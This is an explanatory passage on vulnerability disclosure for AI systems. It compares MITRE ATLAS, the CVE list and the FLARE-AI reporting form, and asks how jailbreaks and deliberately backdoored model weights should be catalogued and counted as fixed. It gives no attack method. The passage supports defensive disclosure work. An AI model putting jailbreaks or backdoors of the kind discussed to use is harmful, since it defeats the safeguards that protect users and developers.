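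MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, accepts reports of every kind of AI incident, so jailbreaks fit it better than they fit the CVE list. But reporting one takes more work. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted 53 fields on the ATLAS form, 15 of them compulsory, compared with seven in total on OpenAI's form for security flaws. A catalogue of methods helps defenders recognise an attack, but it doesn't show which versions of a model are still vulnerable to it.

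### Separate institutions or existing ones

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) calls for a global database of AI vulnerabilities, on the grounds that the CVE list and MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses suit fixed flaws in code, not problems that come from training data or a model's behaviour. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue for a separate disclosure process. They say that a flaw in a model has to meet a standard of statistical validity, since one bad answer may be a fluke, and that concerns such as bias go beyond security. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found that AI still had no widely accepted standard for classifying its weaknesses.

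Defenders of the existing system reply that a new label adds little unless it helps someone fix a problem. NVIDIA asks whether a model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether assigning a number would help users repair that particular model. For extraction, memorisation and adversarial examples, it almost always answers no, because every model is susceptible to them. It makes a possible exception for weights with a deliberate backdoor, since users can identify the bad file and replace it. MITRE adds that its catalogue describes insecure behaviour, whether the cause is code, configuration or data, so it can include learned behaviour.

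NVIDIA's second question is a good test of whether a flaw should get a CVE number, but a flaw that fails it can still be important. If a jailbreak works on every leading model, more people need to hear about it, and a system that tracks individual products is a poor way to tell them.

The existing institutions are also short of capacity. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, which dealt mostly with flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software. Some participants said the number of reports had grown at least tenfold, and many described backlogs and burnout. Sending every jailbreak into the same queue would make both worse. But a new institution would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts, and many AI products need scrutiny for both ordinary software flaws and model flaws such as jailbreaks.

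Longpre and colleagues propose connecting the existing systems instead of replacing them. They compared 12 of these systems and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously, and recipients rarely passed reports on to others who needed them. Their form, FLARE-AI, has six compulsory fields and can send one report to several developers and databases. Its follow-up questions depend on the type of flaw, because developers need details such as the model's version and whether the reporter used a website or an API. Connecting the systems seems a better first step than creating a new authority, since it removes duplicated work without requiring everyone to agree on what a vulnerability is.

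Even with a shared form, it is unclear when a jailbreak counts as fixed. One solution would be to record the model version, the number of attempts and the attack success rate before and after the repair. The record might have to omit the prompt. Publishing details of a memory bug is fairly safe once users have had time to update, but a published jailbreak may still work on other developers' models and on every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.
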